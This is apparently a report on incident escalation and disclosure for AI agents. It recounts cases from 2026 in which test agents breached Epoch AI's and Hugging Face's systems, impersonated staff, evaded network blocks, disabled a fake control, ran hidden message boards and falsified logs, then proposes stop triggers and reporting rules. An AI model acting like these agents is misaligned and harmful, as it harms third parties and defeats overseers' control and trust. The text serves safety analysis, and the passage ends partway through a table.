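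- **20 October.** About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test logs. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents in the test at 80.) Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a message line for the agents. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy.
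- **21 October.** Trajectory Labs found the activity when it read the transcripts in the morning, and told Epoch AI. They agreed to continue only on a local copy of the site.
- **23 October.** Some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's internet address and connected to it directly. Researchers blocked the address, and an agent switched to another. They then routed traffic through a filter, and an agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service.
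- **From 26 October.** Epoch AI agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents had internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and again tried to break in and to impersonate staff.
- **2 November.** Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data, so the event was a near miss for that data. It was also an incident, because the agents crossed a boundary and deceived people.

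The events of 23 October repeated those of 20 October because blocking one address had left the agents with the same impossible goal, order never to stop and path to the internet. Grouping the events by symptom instead of cause hides this repetition, because a direct connection, a second address and a web-reading service look like three new problems. Each got its own technical fix, although the first direct connection on 23 October had shown that the agreed fix had failed. A rule to stop all runs after a second breach of the same boundary would have ended the experiment that day, ten days before the suspension.

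Trajectory Labs had reasons to continue, because it was trying to provoke unauthorised behaviour, so each new workaround was also a result, and from 26 October it had Epoch AI's consent. But on 23 October, the agreement was to keep the agents away from the live site. The company has admitted procedural failings, including starting the first tests without Epoch AI's consent and relying on the model's built-in safeguards without further oversight. Researchers who want the next result are badly placed to decide whether to stop a test, even when they act in good faith.

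### Triggers and the authority to stop

An operator can make most of these decisions in advance. The following scheme is a proposal for agents, and no study supports its exact deadlines.

| Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline | What they can do without further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: harm, a breach of someone else's system, or a score of 500 or more | The person on call for safety | 15 minutes, day or night | Halt every agent that could do the same |
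| Repetition: a breach recurs after a fix, or an agent repeats an action after a person has refused it | The person on call for safety | One hour | Halt every agent in the same project |
| Novelty: the event fits no existing group, and no tested limit on harm exists | An engineer from another team | The same day | Withdraw the tool or token concerned |
| Count: a rate crosses its control limit or its cumulative-sum level | The engineer responsible for that group of events | Two working days | Reduce the agent's permissions |
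| Accumulated risk: events reach the number in a signed acceptance | The manager who signed | Immediately | Software withdraws the tool, and the manager may apply for a renewal |

Repetition has its own row because severity scores can miss it. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to reach apps on its employees' accounts. None of the attempts reached employee data, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. A single failed login would get a low severity score, but an agent that keeps trying after four such instructions shows that telling it to stop is not a working barrier.

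Software should send escalation notices wherever it can, because people often fail to escalate even under clear rules. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports the MERIT trial, in which some Australian hospitals gave staff written criteria for calling an emergency team to a deteriorating patient. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the comparison hospitals. But staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The trial found no substantial reduction in cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care or unexpected deaths.

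The person on call must be able to halt agents without asking the project's manager, who may be asleep or under pressure to deliver. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and could require two people, one from outside the project, and a written explanation of why the event will not recur. AISI's security team showed that a fast halt is possible by stopping every run within an hour of noticing the activity. For actions that take seconds, like the PocketOS deletion, software has to hold them first and then notify a person.

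The operator also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI agent that got onto the internet from a test environment meant to be completely isolated. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept working for more than two hours.

Agents may also interfere with a control they can reach. In the last phase of the Trajectory Labs tests, agents in sealed environments tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their connection. They succeeded in all three complete runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. A stop should therefore act from outside the agent's environment, for example by revoking its tokens and cutting its network connection at a layer it has no permission to change. Staff can rehearse this monthly by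 starting agents in a sandbox, triggering the stop and measuring the time until the last tool call. The rehearsal should include jobs the agents have scheduled and any other agents they have started.

Some of this may become a legal duty for AI developers in the United States. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to MINT Research (2026), the bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down, to have a graduated response, and to report incidents. Each operator would still have to decide which employee may shut a model down, including overnight.

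### Alert fatigue and needless stops

Each trigger adds alerts, and people who receive too many stop reading them carefully. In Anthropic's study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been right, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient.

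Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Some of the drop may be because patients who set off many reminders differ in other ways, but the result is still a reason to avoid sending the same alert repeatedly.

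The alert limit has a large effect on the review workload. With 50 groups of events, each expected to have 6 events a month, alerting at 14 would produce about one false alarm every five or six months, while alerting at 11 would produce about two a month. The lower limit would catch real increases sooner, which may be worth the extra work for groups that involve customer data.

A repeat should update the existing alert and raise its priority, so that staff see one item with a count of 12 instead of 12 separate items. If there is already a backlog, staff can start with the most serious cases. OpenAI did something like this when it began telling outside organisations about its agents' past behaviour. According to thezvi's *What Also Happened*, it started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a third party's website.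 Sorting by severity leaves small events at the bottom of the list, but charts depend on those events, so software should keep counting them even if nobody reads them individually.

Stopping agents costs more than sending an alert, but a stop can be worthwhile even if it usually proves needless. If *q* is the chance that a stop prevents harm, the stop pays for itself when

*q* × cost of the harm > cost of the stop

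Suppose a two-hour halt costs $5,000 in lost work and the harm it might prevent would cost $1 million. The halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm, so an operator could save money overall even if more than 95% of its halts were needless. This calculation leaves out the loss of trust. Engineers who come to expect needless halts may move their work to an environment where the triggers do not apply, and the operator would then lose both its records and its control of that work.

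Stopping an agent can also do damage. Halting it partway through a database migration, for example, can leave half the records in the old format. Nuclear operators face a similar problem, since a serious shutdown carries a small chance of core damage.

An operator can limit this disruption by stopping only as much as the event requires. Revoking one access token affects less work than pausing an agent, and pausing one project affects less than pausing every agent that uses the same model. Before the agent halts, the harness can let a database change finish, or reverse it, unless the change itself is the danger. After a needless stop, staff should record why the trigger fired and adjust it. They should not criticise the person who ordered the stop, or the next person on call may wait for permission.

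## The warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the seven weeks before, so one can check what the rules for recording, classification and escalation would have required each time.

The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended them to work alone and offline. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for its research. Many runs shared the service, and agents discovered they could leave each other notes there.

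The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with help from the notes | Around this date, an internal team saw some of the activity |
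| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | Apparently nothing |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders investigated |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable | Responders discovered the administrator access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nothing |
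| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach and told Hugging Face |

### Late May: a team sees the messages

The internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has published little more about this first signal. It has not identified the team or explained how the team understood what it saw, whom the team told or what the team did.

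OpenAI lets agents communicate in some training tasks and gives some runs limited internet access, so the team may have seen a note from one agent to another as the result of a permitted feature or a wrong setting.

On 26 May, some of the agents also found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used tokens to create a repository on the platform and run a program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach, and it is unclear whether the team saw it.

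### 27 June: an alert and a decision to continue

The June alert was for a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems, so the staff may have thought the test was working as designed. They may also have trusted the sandbox to contain whatever the agents tried. Neither belief would explain why it was acceptable for agents that should have been isolated to exchange messages.

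The published accounts also leave open who made the final decision, whether the responders knew what the other team had seen in May, and whether they told anyone more senior. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator access the day before.

### 5 July: a repair and a restart

After the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had controlled Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had identified. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

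OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet one team had seen the board in use in May, and responders had identified it in June. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether nobody told the leaders about the board or somebody did and they missed its importance. The company does not say when they found out, but responders were dismantling the new board by 20 July.

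Press accounts of a talk OpenAI gave in early August suggest that its engineers knowingly removed the first board. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the agents bringing it back after engineers shut it down. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published three weeks later, describes the board's removal as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. Engineers who knew they had removed a message board would have had a reason to watch for another.

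### 8 to 20 July: the agents regroup

Most of the independent evidence covers the days after the restart. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and read the agents' messages and about 1,300 trajectories. The earliest run in their data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent had reached the internet roughly three hours later.

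The main message board opened late on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test lacked this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

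Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote about using a leaked Hugging Face token, "This is arguably unauthorized." Others declined to take part. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have flagged such statements to staff, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure what the models could do, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have limited the models' abilities.

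Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists as a main finding that OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

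The independent investigation did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators caught the model making mistakes.

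The records may not be fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the trajectories by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the such attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. The two findings may concern different logs. Operators investigating a similar case should compare the trajectories with network records that the agents cannot change.

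### What the rules would have required

These rules were written after the breach and could have been made to fit it, so the table below illustrates them but does not test them. The third column lists the answers to the three classification questions in order.

| Signal | Record | Before / cause / limit | Action under the triggers | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Full | No / no / no | Novelty: withdraw the tool the same day | About 46 days |
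| 27 June | Full | Yes / no / no | Severity or novelty, depending on what responders knew | 14 days |
| 5 July | Full | Yes / partly / no | Severity: halt every agent that could do the same within 15 minutes | 6 days |
| 8 July | Full | Yes / no / no | Repetition: halt every agent in the project within an hour | 3 days |

Action was first required in late May, after agents had crossed two boundaries set by OpenAI, one separating runs from each other and one restricting internet access. The event called for a full record even though it had done no visible harm. Because it had no known cause or tested limit, it would have gone the same day to an engineer from another team with the authority to cut the runs off from Artifactory.

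The score on 27 June would have depended on whether responders knew that agents had already reached the internet in May. Suppose the operator counts a break-in at another company as catastrophic. Responders who thought the network controls still offered limited protection would have scored the event 102 on the aviation matrix, well below the 500 that triggers a halt. If they had known about May, they would have had to rate the barriers as ineffective, for a score of 2,500. A searchable record of earlier incidents would have let them find the May one and give the higher score.

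Without that record, the novelty trigger should still have applied, but the repetition trigger would not have. It requires a breach to recur after a fix, and there is no public evidence that anyone attempted a fix in May. An operator can correct this weakness in the proposed triggers by also escalating any breach that recurs while its record is open.

The restart was the harder decision in July. Responders had good evidence about one flaw in Artifactory and fixed it, but they had not explained why agents kept trying to get around their restrictions, so they could not close the record as fixed. To restart, they would have had to agree with someone outside the project on why the event would not recur. If they had read the preserved storage, they would probably have found the message board.

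A small trial might not have revealed the remaining problem. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues describe two that started boards independently. If one agent in 10,000 starts a board, a trial of 500 agents has only about a 5% chance of including one that does. A better check would have been an alarm on outside connections that the tests should not have made, provided it also covered shared services such as Artifactory. The agents would probably have set it off within hours.

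The 8 July trigger could have worked only with such an alarm, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have seen the agents return to the internet.

### What the stops would have cost

A halt on 27 June, even if it had proved needless, would probably have delayed the test results by only about two days. OpenAI paused cybersecurity tests for about that long in July to repair Artifactory.

Acting in May would have been more disruptive, because the notes came from training runs. Without Artifactory, agents in those runs could not have installed software, and OpenAI might have had to suspend the training of several models because of a few odd messages. Someone could first have spent an afternoon searching the service for more notes, but the rules would have required the engineer to cut off access until the search was complete.

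The total disruption depends on how often similar alerts occur, which OpenAI has not published for its hacking tests. Its monitoring of internal coding agents produced six or seven moderate alerts a day, and stopping a whole programme for each alert would be unworkable. Hacking tests would produce more alerts, since scanning and attacking are part of the work.

Operators can avoid most needless stops by basing triggers on boundary crossings. A port sweep of the assigned target is normal in a hacking test, so it should not trigger a stop. Messages between isolated runs, or internet traffic from an offline test, have few legitimate explanations.

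Under the break-even rule for stops, a halt that loses two days of work would be justified if it had more than a one in 15 chance of preventing a breach that loses 30 days (both durations are invented). This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which would justify halting on weaker evidence. It also assumes that losing a day of testing is as bad as delaying training by a day. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the breach and reported significant costs and delays. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

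### How far the case resembles Columbia

| | Columbia | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | Foam strikes over two decades | Three known signals in about six weeks |
| What staff repaired | The damaged tiles | The flaw in Artifactory |
| What they had not explained | Why foam came off | Why agents kept breaking out |
| When work continued | Two missions flew before the explanation was due | Tests resumed two days after the repair began |
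| What leaders knew | Managers knew about the strikes | Leaders did not know about the message board, or did not see its importance |
| Formal acceptance | Managers signed a certificate to fly | None published |
| Internal challenge | Engineers asked for images of the wing | No public evidence that anyone asked for a stop |

The closest resemblance is between the tile repairs and the repair of Artifactory, because in both cases people fixed what they could see and resumed work while the cause was still active. The advice on 27 June also resembles the "in-family" label, since the alert came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things. But there is no evidence that the responders used such a label or had discussed what counted as normal.

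The case for normalization of deviance is therefore weaker. Different groups at OpenAI may each have seen one event for the first time, with no chance to grow used to it. Structural secrecy, another idea from Vaughan's book on Challenger, fits better. It is her term for the way an organisation's divisions keep information from the people who need it. OpenAI's leaders may never have seen the history of the message board, whereas NASA's managers had seen the history of foam strikes and misjudged it.

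Unlike foam, the agents also changed between signals. The model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. OpenAI also found cases where training had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. Delaying the investigation of an agent in training can therefore make the next event more likely, even if nobody changes the test.

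OpenAI could also have stopped much more easily than NASA. Halting ExploitGym at any time before 11 July would have prevented the breach, whereas nobody could undo the strike on Columbia after launch.

### Hindsight and the response

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". It also acknowledged in the summary that weaknesses in responding to early warnings and escalating them contributed to the incident.

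The responders could tell that the isolation had failed without predicting the attack, because they had already established that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. The signals do look clearer in hindsight. In June, no automated group of agents had been known to attack another company without instructions, and few people would have predicted such an attack from a port sweep.

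Critics judged OpenAI more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes security specialist Jake Williams calling it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not detect the later activity after learning that agents were targeting Artifactory. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI repaired the server but let the models continue training. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable.

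The critics are right about 27 June and 5 July, when the alarms worked and people could have stopped the agents for longer. But detection also failed. OpenAI's account mentions no alert for more than eleven days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. In May, someone saw the problem, but the information apparently never reached the people who could act on it. Better monitors would have helped most after 8 July. For the earlier signals, OpenAI mainly needed shared records and clear authority to stop the agents.

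Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff made a careless decision or a sensible one based on poor information. Jackson and Ford (2026) also criticise the limits of the investigation in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

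### What OpenAI changed

The table gives the main measures that OpenAI had announced by 26 August and the weakness that each one addresses.

| Measure | Weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning in all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No monitor on the July tests | Required |
| Responders receive the most severe alerts day and night, and must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The decision to continue on 27 June | In use |
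| Escalation rules that cover unauthorised communication between runs | The May observation that went no further | In development |
| Named teams with authority to stop a run or approve a restart | The restart on 7 July | In development |
| A tool that halts every test of one type | More than five hours between alert and stop on 19 July | In development |
| Training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | Agents that would not give up | Expanding |

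Under the 30-minute rule, responders need evidence that a run is safe to continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on people, because OpenAI was still working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts. A port sweep in a hacking test might not qualify, so the unfinished escalation rules matter at least as much.

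OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But agents had first reached the internet about 76 hours before they obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, in which case either the monitors missed the first one or the replay did not include it.

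A replay is also an easy test, because the developers already know what the monitors have to find. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past runs. If the replayed system included those improvements, its result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of breach.

An event in September provides better evidence because it was new. During training, a model used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The response was much faster than in July, but one event does not show how often the system works.

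David Robinson, who used to work on safety transparency at OpenAI, argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

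## Sharing reports outside the organisation

After OpenAI published its disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its old test records and found three break-ins by its own models. Its staff had no reason to look for this evidence until they read OpenAI's report.

### What one operator can learn from another

An operator may wait years to see a rare near miss in its own logs. Suppose 20 operators run similar agents, and each has a one in ten chance of seeing a particular kind of near miss in a given year. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one operator sees it that year is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If that operator tells the others, they can check their barriers before most of them encounter the problem.

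Software companies already have a process for sharing security flaws, in which someone reports the flaw, the maker issues a patch, and the flaw gets a public identifier. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, argues that this process suits agents badly because there may be nothing to patch when an agent uses access it should not have. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

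Other operators need enough detail to look for the same thing. For the blocked mass kill at Anthropic, a useful report might contain:

- the task, and the command that the agent tried to run
- the versions of the model and scaffold
- the barrier that stopped the command, and any barrier behind it
- how many runs staff searched, and how many contained a similar attempt
- a log search or sandbox test that others can repeat

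Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether the agent does this once in a hundred sessions or once in a million.

### What holds companies back

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same facts. Near-miss reports carry a particular risk because they can show that a company could have foreseen a later accident. California's attorney general already argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. A court can still order a company that keeps quiet to hand over its internal logs, but a written analysis saves the other side a lot of work.

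Concern for their reputation also deters companies from sharing reports. The public usually learns of an accident, but a company can easily keep a near miss quiet. Some companies still publish embarrassing events. In October 2026, the month it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications on a live US government website.

A detailed report can also help an attacker repeat the event. If OpenAI had published the flaw in Artifactory before JFrog had a fix, it would have endangered other companies that use the software.

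Trajectories are hard to share because they contain customers' files, messages and access tokens. Redacting these may also remove the text that misled the agent. The evidence may be spread across the model's developer, a cloud provider and the operator, and their contracts may restrict what each can share. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and recommended common formats for reports.

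Large AI developers have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the parties. A near miss without an attacker could count as a flaw, but it is unclear how much the companies use the agreement, if at all.

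### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of agent incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation hosts the discussion of the draft.

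Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report "certain near misses". An operator would still have to report an incident if its agent believed it was in a simulation, so Anthropic's break-ins would have been reportable.

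The list suits security breaches better than accidents inside an operator's own systems. The mass kill at Anthropic threatened only Anthropic's training jobs, so it would qualify at most as a near miss. Even the PocketOS deletion fits none of the three descriptions well, because the agent destroyed its own operator's data.

The deadlines below combine the accounts of Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

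| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Reports on the repairs |

Members would keep the prompts, the agent's traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. SAFE's reviewers would examine everything from the model to the people supervising it. They could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other operators.

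The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for SAFE, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder. These comparisons mix different parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies on written accounts from individuals and refers accidents to other agencies. SAFE would take reports from companies, include events that caused harm and use the agents' logs, so it would also resemble airlines' flight data monitoring and official accident investigations.

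SAFE also has no safe harbour, a legal promise that limits how others can use a report against the company that made it. Similar protection encourages pilots to report. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, notes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a member had preserved. Removing names would help less than it does in aviation, where many pilots make the same mistakes, such as drifting off their assigned altitude. A report that hundreds of agents attacked a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI whatever an analyst deleted.

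Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He works for one of the proposal's main backers, and supporting a draft is much easier for a company than submitting a report that could damage it.

Under the proposal, no single company would control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". A regulator attending as an observer might still act on what it learned, so SAFE would need a rule about who sees confidential reports.

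In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no adopted version appears to have been published since. Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft came out. Without them, SAFE would lack first-hand reports from the developers whose models were involved in many of the known incidents.

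### Reporting to the US government

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes three voluntary practices on reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. To notify the government, companies report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it and can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to AI centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also ask companies to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

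This channel covers near misses, but the agencies have left a common severity score for future work. Until they produce one, each company sets its own scale, so two companies may describe the same event very differently.

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies tell companies to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to be told.

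The White House has begun work on a broader reporting process. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer writes. He described the government in early November as still setting up the process.

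OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a formal government disclosure process for significant incidents, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. The effect of such a process would depend largely on whether it comes with legal duties, legal protection or neither, since a task force's statement is not a law.

### What the law requires

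The EU, California and New York have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, applies from 1 January 2027.

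| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | No |
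| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, described below | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Much as in California |

European reports go to the EU's AI Office, California's to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and generally uses the same definition of a serious incident for them.

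### A breach below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The reason may lie in how SB 53 defines its four kinds of critical safety incident.

1. *Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.* No death or injury is known to have followed the breach.
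2. *A catastrophic risk causes harm.* The law sets this level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event.
3. *A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.* OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the known damage was to computer systems.
4. *A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.* This requires no harm, but it excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

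The last is the closest match. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of some trajectories, and ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not deception. But someone would still have to show that the falsification was meant to defeat OpenAI's controls and that it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A law based on harm therefore did not cover an attack by about 700 agents on another company. It would also exclude almost every near miss before such an attack, including the agents' message board in May and their takeover of Artifactory in June. A regulator relying only on this law would not learn of the problem until someone had been hurt, unless the problem met the narrow test for deception.

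The European rules are broader. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach. The code sets a five-day limit for first reports of cybersecurity breaches. If that limit applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the first report was due by 25 July. The European rules probably would not have covered the earlier warnings either, because nobody yet knew of a serious breach.

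Legislators have reasons to set a high threshold for mandatory reporting. If they made every near miss reportable, they would need to define "near miss" precisely enough to impose fines, and companies would probably report thousands of trivial cases to be safe. A narrower rule could cover any event in which an agent crossed from an isolated test into the internet or someone else's system, whether or not it did harm. Companies and regulators can both check network records to see whether that happened.

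### How long disclosure took

The table gives the dates for three cases from 2026.

| Event | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
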